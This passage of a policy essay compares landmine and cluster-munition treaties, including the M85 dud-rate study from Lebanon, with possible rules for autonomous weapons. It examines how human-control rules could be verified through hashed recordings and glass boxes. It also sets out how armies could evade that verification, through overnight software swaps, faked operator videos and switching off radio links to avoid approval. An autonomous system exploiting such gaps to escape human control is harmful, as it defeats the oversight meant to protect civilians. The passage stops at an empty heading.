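On one occasion, outsiders managed to count a weapon's failures in the field and compare them with its test results. After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, deminers in southern Lebanon searched for unexploded bomblets of an Israeli type called the M85. The maker put the failure rate below 1%, but the deminers found that about 10% had failed at the sites they examined most closely. States were then arguing over whether to limit cluster munitions by a numerical threshold or ban them outright, as they had with landmines a decade earlier. The treaties that resulted are the closest precedent for the choice between a performance standard and a human control rule.

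### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon. Once a soldier has laid it, it explodes under whoever steps on it, and it may stay live for decades after the war.

In 1996, states agreed in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to limit how many anti-personnel mines may still work after a set time. According to a Polish explanatory memorandum on Inforlex, at least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and each must have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The limits cover mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and other anti-personnel mines outside areas that the army has fenced, guarded and marked.

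If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to be live after a month and 10 after four months. If 10% fail to destroy themselves, the backup may fail in only 1 in 100 of those. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the backup can be a battery that the mine needs in order to work, and a battery runs down whatever else goes wrong. Proving that mines meet the four-month limit is harder, because examiners would have to leave about 3,000 mines in place for 120 days and find none of them live. The protocol's text, in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II*, requires strict compliance with the limits, but no international body tests the mines.

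The protocol also has a simple design rule that a mine must contain enough metal to give a detector the same signal as 8 grams of iron in one piece. Anyone with the mine and a detector can check this in a minute, whereas nobody can tell from looking at a mine how often its self-destruct mechanism works.

These rules limit how long a mine is dangerous and how hard it is to find. They set a performance standard for reliability but do not require a mine to distinguish civilians from combatants, so on its first day, a mine that meets all of them will kill a child as readily as any other mine.

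The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines however reliably they switch themselves off. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it within two days of its opening for signature on 3 December 1997. It covers mines that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not mines that a soldier sets off by remote control after looking at the target. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* treats this difference as evidence that states banned the mines partly because nobody controls when they explode, and offers the convention as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

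That is only partly convincing, because the convention does not ban anti-vehicle mines, and nobody controls when those explode either. The convention is a better precedent for the ICRC's proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest.

### The M85 in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Some fail to explode on landing, and these duds can kill people years later. Israel Military Industries developed the M85 because older American bomblets left so many duds.

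An artillery shell carries 49 M85 bomblets and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. Each weighs about 300 grams and trails a ribbon, which slows it and unscrews a striker. The spin it got from the shell then moves a slide that brings the detonator into position, arming it. The bomblet should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should set it off a few seconds later.

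According to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears mines, producers persuaded many countries, including Norway, to buy this kind of bomblet by showing them test results with failure rates as low as 1%. In 2004 the Norwegian government announced a maximum failure rate of 1% for all its cluster munitions, whatever the climate or terrain. The British army fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, and its commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail.

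When states began talks on a cluster munitions treaty in 2007, some wanted to ban only those without a self-destruct mechanism, or those with a failure rate above a set limit, such as 1%. Their best example of a weapon that should remain legal was the M85. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) therefore examined how the weapon had performed in Lebanon. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment and Østern for Norwegian People's Aid, which was campaigning for a ban.

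Israel had not disclosed where it fired the shells or how many, so the researchers worked out the number of bomblets from the debris, counting 49 for each shell they identified. A shell's empty casing lands beyond the bomblets and usually leaves a clear crater, and its base falls among or behind them. A clearance team searched the surface and then 20 centimetres of soil, stopping 50 metres beyond the last object found. It photographed every dud and recorded its position. The researchers also included some duds that other teams had already removed, if they could establish where each had been.

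The evidence was good enough to calculate a failure rate at three sites:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together that is 42 duds from 392 bomblets. At a failure rate of 1%, there should have been about 4.

The sample is biased, as King and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. People reported a site only if they found duds there, so a site where every bomblet exploded would not have been on the list. At a failure rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds. Leaving those shells out would raise the apparent rate at sites hit by a single shell to 2.6%, not to 10%. The sample could still overstate the average rate for the whole of Lebanon, which the researchers did not try to estimate. At one other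 site, a different organisation put the rate at 1.5 to 3%, though it expected a full search to find more duds.

The researchers also left out shells that opened too low or hit the ground unopened, which lowered their figures, because those failures reveal little about the bomblet. At CBU 601 Alpha, three such shells had left another 43 duds. Including them would have raised the site's failure rate from 12.2% to 25%. A farmer has to avoid all 49 duds, whichever part failed. Testers of the road-patrolling drone would similarly have to decide whether to count a wrongful attack caused by the officer entering the wrong coordinates.

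### Why the tests missed the problem

Norway had tested its own M85s in 2006, in a trial that King and colleagues considered one of the most accurate of its kind. Its army fired 192 shells at a test range, and 104 of the 9,408 bomblets (1.11%) failed. With a sample that large, chance cannot explain why the result was so different from those in Lebanon.

One reason was that the range was flat, hard gravel, on which almost every armed bomblet explodes on impact. The self-destruct mechanism is needed only when an armed bomblet fails to do so, which happened just 35 times in more than 9,000 trials. The army had therefore hardly tested the feature that was meant to justify an exemption. The mechanism worked in 26 of the 35 cases and failed in 9. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had armed,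 so both the impact fuse and the self-destruct mechanism had failed in them. The two use the same detonator, so one faulty part can disable both.

The failure rate also depended on the firing charge, because more propellant makes a shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets as they leave it. In the Norwegian test, the rate was 0.92% with the smaller charge and 1.47% with the larger one, so the M85 would have met Norway's limit if the army had used only the smaller charge. Britain and Israel have longer guns that can fire a still larger charge, which the test did not include.

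The bomblets in Lebanon were about 16 years old, roughly twice the age of the Norwegian ones, which may explain some of the difference, although the researchers doubted that age had much effect. Conditions in Lebanon had been fairly favourable, so they expected even worse results from badly stored bomblets landing on soft ground or in thick vegetation.

### Changing what counts as a failure

The M85's manufacturer also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counted only duds that had armed. By that definition, Norway's test had 9 failures instead of 104, a rate of about 0.1%. In 2007 Germany proposed a protocol that would ban cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. A weapon with a 10% failure rate could have met that limit if only one in eleven of its duds had armed.

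Norwegian researchers then tested whether unarmed duds were harmless. To imitate rough handling, they put 133 of them, of two types, in cement mixers for up to half an hour each. They expected none to explode, but 32 did. A drone manufacturer could redefine failure in a similar way, for example by counting only wrongful attacks that killed someone.

A threshold for the failure rate also puts no limit on the number of duds. Israel fired roughly four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds. Human Rights Watch reported that cluster munitions had caused 192 civilian casualties there by January 2008, including 20 deaths. A good test result can also lead an army to fire more bomblets. King and colleagues cite an earlier Human Rights Watch finding that British forces in Iraq took less care with the M85 because of its promised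 low failure rate.

### The American 1% policy

In June 2008 US Defence Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy under which, after 2018, American forces would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. The ten-year delay allowed time to develop replacements. The limit applied across the range of conditions in which the forces intended to use a weapon, which is better than a limit that applies only at one test range. But the policy counted only submunitions that had armed, so it had the same flaw as the German proposal.

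The Pentagon did not replace its stocks in time. In November 2017, about a year before the deadline, Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan issued a new policy that let commanders keep using the old weapons until there were enough new ones. The policy set no new deadline. It required new cluster munitions to meet the 1% limit or have advanced features that make duds less dangerous.

The Pentagon therefore abandoned the limit just before it would have deprived the armed forces of a weapon they wanted. The limit was an internal policy, so the department that had to comply with it could also change it. A drone standard that exists only in a Pentagon directive would have the same weakness.

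The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025). The transfers reportedly included shells with older bomblets that have no self-destruct mechanism. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid estimates from clearance work that at least 20% of these bomblets fail.

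### An exemption based on design

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, contains no maximum failure rate. It bans cluster munitions as a class, but its definition leaves out munitions that have all five of the features in Article 2(2)(c), which Britain's *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010) reproduces. A shell of M85s has none of them:

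| Required feature | Shell of M85s |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | About 0.3 kilograms |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | No sensor, explodes where it lands |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | A slow-burning fuse |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

The M85 study, which informed the negotiations according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), gives several reasons not to use a failure rate as the standard. Test results had not predicted what happened in combat. Nobody could have checked compliance without agreed test methods and far more openness than most states would accept. A failure rate also does nothing to protect civilians from bomblets that work properly, which kill by exploding over a wide area. The article covers that danger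 too, since one stated purpose of the five features is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects".

Campaigners also shifted the burden of proof to governments. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), when governments asked for exemptions, campaigners challenged them to show conclusively that a particular weapon was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians. This account comes from the side that largely won, and the exemption also suited armies that were buying more advanced weapons. Norway's defence researchers had concluded that sensor-fuzed warheads, which scan the ground and fire at a vehicle they detect, would be clearly better than cluster munitions when combined with ordinary shells (FFI, 2007). A rule based on tests would have been hard to apply to these warheads, because they are very expensive and showing that fewer than 1% fail would take about 300 firings without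 a failure.

The limit on the number of submunitions works even when nobody knows the failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid gives the example of 500 missiles that each carry 950 submunitions. If 10% of the submunitions fail, the missiles would leave 47,500 duds. At the same failure rate, 500 missiles with nine submunitions each would leave 450 duds, and 500 with a single warhead each would leave 50.

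A submunition with the third feature, which detects and attacks a vehicle without further human action, is an autonomous weapon, so the convention exempts weapons partly because they choose their own targets. The submunition only has to be "designed to" detect and attack a target, and the convention does not require any evidence that it can tell a tank from a bus. Attacking one object at a time is probably an improvement on scattering bomblets over a whole field. But the clause has a large gap as a model for regulating autonomous weapons, because it assumes the ability that a performance standard is supposed to test.

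Several major military powers never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Some of them negotiated a weaker protocol within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft in United Nations (2010) would have banned cluster munitions except those described in a technical annex, and would have let states delay compliance for eight years, then for up to four more. States never adopted the protocol.

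### Withdrawals from the bans

States have also left categorical bans. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, a decision that at least 47 countries condemned. The ICRC called the withdrawal unprecedented for a global humanitarian treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left the Ottawa Convention. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the Ottawa Convention for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the convention does not allow this, according to Global Rift. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production of anti-personnel mines.

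The argument from reliability is also being made again, for example in Lithuania's notice of withdrawal from the convention, which said that better self-destruct mechanisms have made cluster munitions acceptable. Norwegian People's Aid re-released the M85 study in September 2025 to answer such claims, and it knows of no new cluster munition that changes the study's main conclusions. Lithuania did not have to prove its claim, because a state can leave the convention whatever its reasons.

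Even so, the ban on cluster munitions has held up better among its members than the American threshold did. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), the convention still has 112 parties, and none is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred the weapons since joining, although reported use in Mali needs further investigation. Parties have destroyed 179 million submunitions. Meanwhile, Israel has resumed production under a contract with the Pentagon, and there is evidence that the United States intends to make cluster munitions again.

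This does not prove that bans last longer than thresholds, because the threshold was one government's policy and the ban was a treaty. The Pentagon needed only a memo to drop its threshold, whereas a state leaving the Ottawa Convention has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. A threshold in a treaty would presumably also be harder to drop. For example, the five states that left the Ottawa Convention are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits of 10% and 1 in 1,000 still apply to them.

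### Where the comparison with autonomous weapons fails

A dud rate is much easier to measure than discrimination. A dud stays where it fell, and any competent deminer can recognise it. King and colleagues knew that each shell held 49 bomblets, so they could calculate a failure rate without help from the Israeli army. Investigators on the drone's road could count the burnt-out lorries but not the lorries the drone had not attacked, and they would have to find out whether each burnt-out lorry had been carrying ammunition.

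Military and civilian interests also aligned more closely for bomblets than they do for drones. Duds endanger the army's own advancing soldiers and leave their targets undamaged, so armies and civilians both want fewer of them. With a drone, a stricter setting for identifying targets spares more lorries but misses more tanks. The M85's test results were misleading even though its users had good reason to want a reliable bomblet, so certifiers should be at least as suspicious of a drone's test results.

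Two other differences favour a performance standard for drones. Examiners can test a drone on real patrols without letting it fire, but there was no harmless way to test the M85 in battle. Banning cluster munitions also left armies with alternatives that create far fewer duds, such as ordinary shells, whereas the alternative to a drone may be a crew that makes more mistakes.

States could still copy the limit on numbers. A drone that carries two warheads cannot make more than two wrongful attacks per flight, whatever its error rate, and an inspector can count the warheads without seeing any test results. An army could get around the limit by launching more drones, so the rule would also have to limit the number of flights.

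## What other states could verify under each kind of rule

An inspector can count a drone's warheads but cannot tell by looking at it how often it would make mistakes or whether a person approves its attacks. A national certifier can demand the manufacturer's files, but a rival government sees only what the army using the drone agrees to show it. Verification matters because one side's restraint depends partly on the other's. If one army's drones wait for an operator while the enemy's fire at once, the first army may lose its drones before they can fire. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same.

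Nuclear inspectors could often measure what they needed to know. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

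### Evidence that a drone met a performance standard

Suppose two rival states agree that a drone may fire by itself only if it misidentifies fewer civilian vehicles than human crews do. One of them announces that its road-patrolling drone has an error rate of 3% and its crews 5%. To check this, the other state's inspectors would need:

- the test data, meaning the images, the drone's answers and the correct answers
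- the test conditions, such as how many of the flights took place at dusk
- the software now on the drones, to confirm that it is the version the army tested
- the human baseline, meaning the crews' results and how long they had been on duty

An enemy could use all of this. The test data would show which camouflage nets hid tanks from the drone, the conditions would show the weather in which the army does not trust it, and the crews' results would show when in a shift they make the most mistakes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) attributes the general point to the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival also reveals weaknesses. The army could withhold the most sensitive images, but those are the hard cases that inspectors most need to see.

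Cryptography could help with part of this. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one state run an agreed program on secret data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. The army could use them to prove that the drone scored 3% on a certain set of images, but not that the images were realistic or correctly labelled. Inspectors could supply their own images, but they might then submit 500 pictures of tanks under one kind of net and learn from the score whether the net works. Telling them only whether the drone passed or failed on a large, mixed set would reveal much less. Daley wants designers to measure such leaks, and calls it conjecture that monitoring of AI computing could limit them when a determined state is seeking the information.

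Even a perfect inspection would cover only the software on the drone that day. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that a state can update its software after the inspectors leave, far more easily than it can build extra missiles. Inspectors could detect such a change with a hash, a short code that a mathematical function calculates from a file of any length. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of the Book of Genesis, which one common function turns into 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. Inspectors could keep the hash of the tested software and compare it with the hashes of software on drones chosen at random. If 5% of a large fleet ran different software, checking 60 drones would give them a 95% chance of finding a mismatch.

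But a mismatch shows only that the software has changed, not how. The engineers may have taught the drone to recognise excavators, or they may have lowered its threshold for firing. Honest armies will update their drones often, so inspectors would find many mismatches. If a new version comes out every week, a certificate may be out of date within a week. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the state of each system's model and tying the weapons review to it. Inspectors would then know which version a government had approved, but they would have to examine a new set of tests for every update.

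### Why nobody can see human control from outside

Under a human control rule, inspectors need to establish that a person decided on each attack, which does not require the test data. They cannot establish this by looking at the drone. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that normally has an operator, because the camera, radio and warhead are the same in both modes. Reading the software before a war would be very intrusive, and the army could replace it the next day. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

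The hardware of a drone downed on the battlefield gives some evidence of whether it acted alone. If it has no means of receiving orders, it probably did. Kallenborn also regards the lack of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone could not have acted alone. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, and is probably right about small drones, because an ordinary processor may be enough for them to act alone. Finding an AI chip proves little either, since a drone with an operator may use one to follow a target the operator has chosen.

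Mittelsteadt's most useful idea is to inspect only the part of the drone that releases the weapon. Engineers would route every order to fire through a small program that accepts orders only from sources the inspectors have examined. The army could keep the rest secret, including navigation and target recognition. If an order could come from a part the inspectors had not seen, they would assume that AI might have given it. Few existing drones would allow these parts to be separated so cleanly. If an order arrived by radio, the program also could not show whether a person or a computer had sent it.

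### The Gubrud and Altmann scheme

Since checks in advance fail, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking afterwards. Both are physicists, and they wrote for ICRAC, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. With Altmann's later refinements, the scheme works as follows for a drone that fires a missile:

1. The operator and the responsible commander unlock the console with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
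2. The console records what the operator sees, the orders given, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The recording runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to fire. The army keeps it.
3. The console calculates a hash of the recording. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash with the time of the order.
4. A second glass box on the drone notes when the missile leaves and stores a hash of the drone's own data. It also receives the console's hash and time over the radio link.
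5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes, but not the recordings.
6. Months later, the organisation selects some attacks, at random or because someone has raised doubts, and asks for the recordings. It hashes each one and compares the result with the code it already holds.

If the army has altered the recording since the attack, the codes will not match. The order's timestamp must also be earlier than the launch, and the console's hash in the drone's box shows that the console and drone were in contact. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar approach for monitoring computers that run AI, with sealed evidence and random samples that examiners open later.

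Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose an army has carried out 1,000 attacks and faked the recordings of 20 of them. If the organisation examines 150 recordings at random and can recognise a fake, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The scheme is also fairly cheap. Altmann writes that armies already record their remote attacks routinely, so they would only have to add the boxes and the hashing software. It reveals much less than opening test files would, because inspectors see only selected recordings of old attacks. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the hashes would find only "strings of gibberish". This claim is slightly optimistic, since each hash comes with a time, and a list of times shows when and how often the army attacks.

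Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to recognise a lawful target without relying on the machine's assessment. The recordings could show whether an operator pressed the button and also whether they approved each target after 20 seconds, as officers reportedly did with Lavender's suggestions. But the scheme suits only the strictest form of human control. If an officer may set limits on target, area and time and then leave the drone alone for two hours, the console will have no firing order to record. Inspectors would need the officer's instructions and the drone's own log of where it went and what it attacked.

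### A disputed strike in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn recounts that Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones can have the technology.

If the scheme had been in force, the treaty organisation could have asked whoever launched the drone for the recording. A genuine video of an operator choosing the soldiers would have shown that a human had selected the targets. But the Kargu-2 explodes on its target, which would destroy any box it carried. For such weapons, Altmann suggests that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack and that the station calculate both hashes. The second record would then not come from a separate device, so it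 would be easier to forge. And if an armed group outside the treaty launched the drone, there might be no recording.

A missing recording is hard to interpret even when a member state fired the weapon, because shelling can destroy the console that stored it. If the treaty counted every missing recording as a breach, it would condemn armies that lost theirs innocently, but if it excused every loss, armies could destroy incriminating recordings without consequence. Requiring armies to copy each recording to a second site within a day or so would make innocent losses rarer, so repeated losses would become suspicious.

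Investigators could also look for signs of autonomy in how the drones behaved. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions faster than a person could manage and for hundreds of drones adapting together to events. Altmann suggests also looking for swarms that split into more groups than an army could plausibly have operators for. These signs are useful for investigating mass attacks but would reveal little about one drone following a few soldiers. Wreckage may contain flight logs and images, but military drones often encrypt their data or self-destruct.

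### A second set of software

Suppose an army shows inspectors 5,000 drones with software that waits for an operator, but keeps another version that doesn't wait and installs it on all of them on the first day of a war. This is a break-out, in which a state suddenly abandons a limit to gain an advantage before its rivals can respond. Building more missiles takes months or years, whereas an army might install new software overnight.

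Mittelsteadt quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who said that effective verification should detect a significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. The Gubrud and Altmann scheme cannot meet this standard, because the organisation may not see the recordings for a year. The scheme can still deter a government that expects to answer for its conduct after the war, and it lets a government refute a false accusation.

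An army could also cheat secretly without removing the glass boxes. The drone would choose the target, and the console would produce a fake video of an operator choosing it. A hash proves that nobody has changed a recording since the console sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine. The time stamps help a little, because the army would need to have the fake order ready before the drone fired. This was much harder in 2013 than it is now, because software can now generate convincing video. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that certain attacks go ahead only if several designated officers approve them through separately administered systems. This would stop one compromised component from authorising an attack, but it would not stop a government that controls all the systems. Altmann acknowledges that the ways of cheating still need systematic study.

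Gubrud and Altmann's main reply is that militarily potent autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. But a human control rule allows an army to develop recognition software as an aid to operators and compare its output with their decisions on thousands of real patrols. The army would have to hide only the tests of the final step, in which the drones fire without waiting for an operator and perhaps coordinate as a swarm.

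Under a performance standard, the army already has drones that fire by themselves and soldiers trained to use them, and it does not have to hide either. To break the rule, an officer only has to extend the permitted area from ten kilometres of road to a whole province, or lower the score at which the drone fires.

### Using the same records to audit performance

If every army with remotely operated weapons kept the recordings, investigators could also use them to count how often human operators hit the wrong target. This would begin to supply the missing record of human error in real strikes.

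To let inspectors audit the road-patrolling drone's error rate, the army would have to seal a record of every vehicle the drone detected, including those it did not attack. Each record would contain the image, the software's score, the firing threshold and the hash of the software version in use. Inspectors could then open a random sample.

They would still need evidence from the ground about what each vehicle was carrying. Secrecy would also be a greater problem than with the original scheme because a year-old record of the drone's mistakes, unlike a year-old video of an operator's hands, is very useful to an enemy if the drone is still in service.

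Even an army that followed a human control rule may also hesitate to give inspectors its recordings, because a recording that proves an operator chose the target could show that the target was a civilian bus. A performance audit deliberately looks for such cases. Armies might cooperate more if inspectors published only totals, but victims would then learn nothing about their own cases.

### How the rules compare

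The table compares a performance standard with a requirement that a person approve each attack and with a physical limit, such as a ban on all small armed drones.

| | Performance standard | Human approval of each attack | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach before use | Possible only with the test data and the exact software | Almost impossible | Fairly easy when inspectors can see the weapons |
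| Detecting a breach after use | Requires records of hundreds of vehicles, including those spared | One attack can be enough, if the records are genuine | Often possible from wreckage |
| Cost in secrecy | High, because the data show how to defeat the weapon | Moderate, because inspectors see selected old recordings | Low |
| Ease of breaking out | Very easy, by changing a setting | Easy, by changing the software | Harder, because the state has to build or modify weapons |

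After an attack, a rule requiring human approval has a clear advantage over a performance standard. A single attack without approval breaks the rule, whereas a single burnt-out lorry is consistent with a standard that allows mistakes with 3% of civilian vehicles. But people living along the road can count burnt-out lorries without the army's help, and they cannot see whether an operator approved the strikes.

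The physical limit is the easiest rule in the table to verify because it does not depend on software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because inspectors could not easily tell which missiles had them. But a ban on small armed drones would also remove those with careful human operators. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification but comes too late, since about 40 countries have armed drones. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones, and neither is likely to give them up.

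Physical access is more useful for monitoring AI development than for monitoring drones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspecting data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. A large data centre is hard to hide, and its operators cannot quickly replace it with another. Inspectors who examine a drone, however, cannot tell what software it will run later.

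States decide partly on political grounds how much doubt about compliance to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, but no seismologist had calculated either number. Later that year, governments agreed on a treaty that did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. A government that dislikes limits on autonomous weapons can similarly treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that no agreement would work. Altmann says that states have sometimes used this argument as a pretext for rejecting arms control.

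### Rules that hold without inspectors

Several arms control agreements have lasted with little or no verification, although Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) maintain in *Trust but Quantify* that an agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. Gubrud and Altmann mention as examples the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, which states regularly respect. Scharre, writing in a United Nations collection (UNODA, 2017), concludes that states can do without formal inspections if they have some other way to see what their rivals are doing. He thinks fear of retaliation in kind restrains them most.

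Autonomous weapons fit this pattern badly. A drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link is useful in battle, whereas the banned bullets and lasers were not especially useful. Retaliation also depends on noticing the violation. Soldiers know when someone has used gas on them, but they may never find out whether a person approved the drone strike that hit them.

The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, reportedly in part because it assumed the Americans had one too. Fujimoto and Benz add that decades of negotiation have not produced a formal system for verifying compliance with the ban, because so many laboratories and companies use the same technology for peaceful purposes. They expect compliance to be even harder to verify for military AI.

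AMC Insights (2026) is more hopeful about norms, arguing that the ban on cluster munitions meant that using them damaged a state's reputation. It recommends negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, without waiting for every military power. However, cluster munitions leave duds in fields for journalists to photograph, while shaming a government for letting a drone decide whether to attack requires evidence that the drone made that decision.

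The wording of a rule also affects whether it lasts. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans have generally held better than rules that allow a weapon in some wartime circumstances but not in others. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities, which were of the second kind, both collapsed. A performance standard, with its approved contexts and error rates, closely resembles those limits. Requiring a person to decide on each attack is simpler, but it also permits a drone in one mode and forbids the same drone in another, so its advantage is modest.

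Fujimoto and Benz suggest that a state might want even adversaries it distrusts to keep people in charge of their weapons, because it fears machines acting alone more than it fears those people. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false. A state's interest in its adversaries' human control is strongest for weapons that could start a war or make one much worse, and weaker for a drone hunting tanks on a road.

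States could start keeping sealed records before they agree on a treaty. A treaty may take a while, since the 2026 Geneva conference left open whether any accord would be binding. In March Stop Killer Robots urged states to put a reference to traceability back in the draft text. Altmann suggests that armies voluntarily deposit their hashes with a trusted intermediary, which could confirm after a disputed strike that a recording was authentic. If an army released recordings whenever they cleared it of blame, it would then have to explain why it had released none for other strikes.

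## Both rules applied to four weapons, and rules that combine them

A strict human control rule requires a person to approve every attack. It leads to much the same result as a performance standard when the weapon is a ship's missile defence or a drone hunting fighters in a town. The two rules conflict mainly over weapons that hunt radars or tanks.

### A ship's defence against missiles

Suppose a missile flying at 800 metres a second comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a warship. It will arrive in about 31 seconds. An officer may be able to approve one shot in that time, but if eight missiles arrive together, the officer has about four seconds for each decision. Taken literally, the strict rule forbids the Phalanx's automatic mode just when the crew most needs it. Hardly anyone wants that, so supporters of human control usually accept human supervision with the power to veto in this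 case.

The gun would easily beat a slow crew at stopping missiles, so a performance test should concentrate on false positives. Examiners could feed it recorded radar tracks of airliners, helicopters and friendly fighters and count how often it would have fired. The recordings should include friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship, since the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

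Far out at sea, both rules would then allow automatic fire with the crew watching. In a harbour beside an airport, the performance standard could be the stricter rule. It would forbid automatic fire if the gun kept mistaking landing aircraft for missiles, whereas a rule that only required a crew with a veto would still allow it.

### A munition that seeks radars

Nobody approves the particular radar that a Harpy attacks, so the strict rule forbids the weapon everywhere, even over empty sea. To meet a performance standard, the Harpy would have to distinguish military radars from those at airports and on merchant ships. Engineers can test this ability on recorded signals, and the Harpy might well classify them as accurately as a person, who would also need instruments to analyse them.

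But a munition that detects only radar signals cannot detect a school bus beside the radar. A standard that covers proportionality and precautions would have to restrict its use to places where civilians do not go. The army would need evidence about the place as well as the weapon, such as several days of aerial video showing that nobody approaches the radar sites, and this evidence becomes less reliable the longer the munition circles.

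The performance standard would therefore permit the munition over open sea and forbid it over a town. A looser human control rule, which lets an officer set limits on target, area and time, would do the same for similar reasons. The strict human control rule differs only in empty places, where it would forbid the munition.

### A drone hunting tanks in open country

The two rules conflict much more over the road-patrolling drone. It could plausibly pass a test, because tanks have known shapes and examiners can check whether it identified them correctly. But civilians also use the road, so a person reviewing its choice of targets might still prevent some wrongful attacks.

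The army would need several thousand trials, spread over about 150 days, to compare the drone with the army's crews and to show that the drone detects nearby civilians. An army that already patrols the road could run these trials.

The choice of rule matters most when the enemy jams the radio link. Suppose that in one month the drone finds 40 tanks and meets 400 civilian vehicles while the link is down. Under the strict rule, it attacks none of them. Under the performance standard, it can attack the 40 tanks, but at its 3% error rate it also wrongly attacks about 12 civilian vehicles. The strict rule gives the better result if one wrongful attack is worse than about 3.3 missed tanks, provided the army does not respond by shelling the road.

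When the radio link works, autonomy mainly saves time, and a short delay rarely matters against a tank on a ten-kilometre stretch of open road, which will usually still be there a minute later. An army could therefore require approval whenever the link works and let a certified drone fire by itself only when the link fails. But an impatient unit could avoid seeking approval by switching off the radio, so the certifier would have to check the drone's logs for signs of jamming and treat unexplained losses of contact as breaches.

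### A drone hunting fighters among civilians

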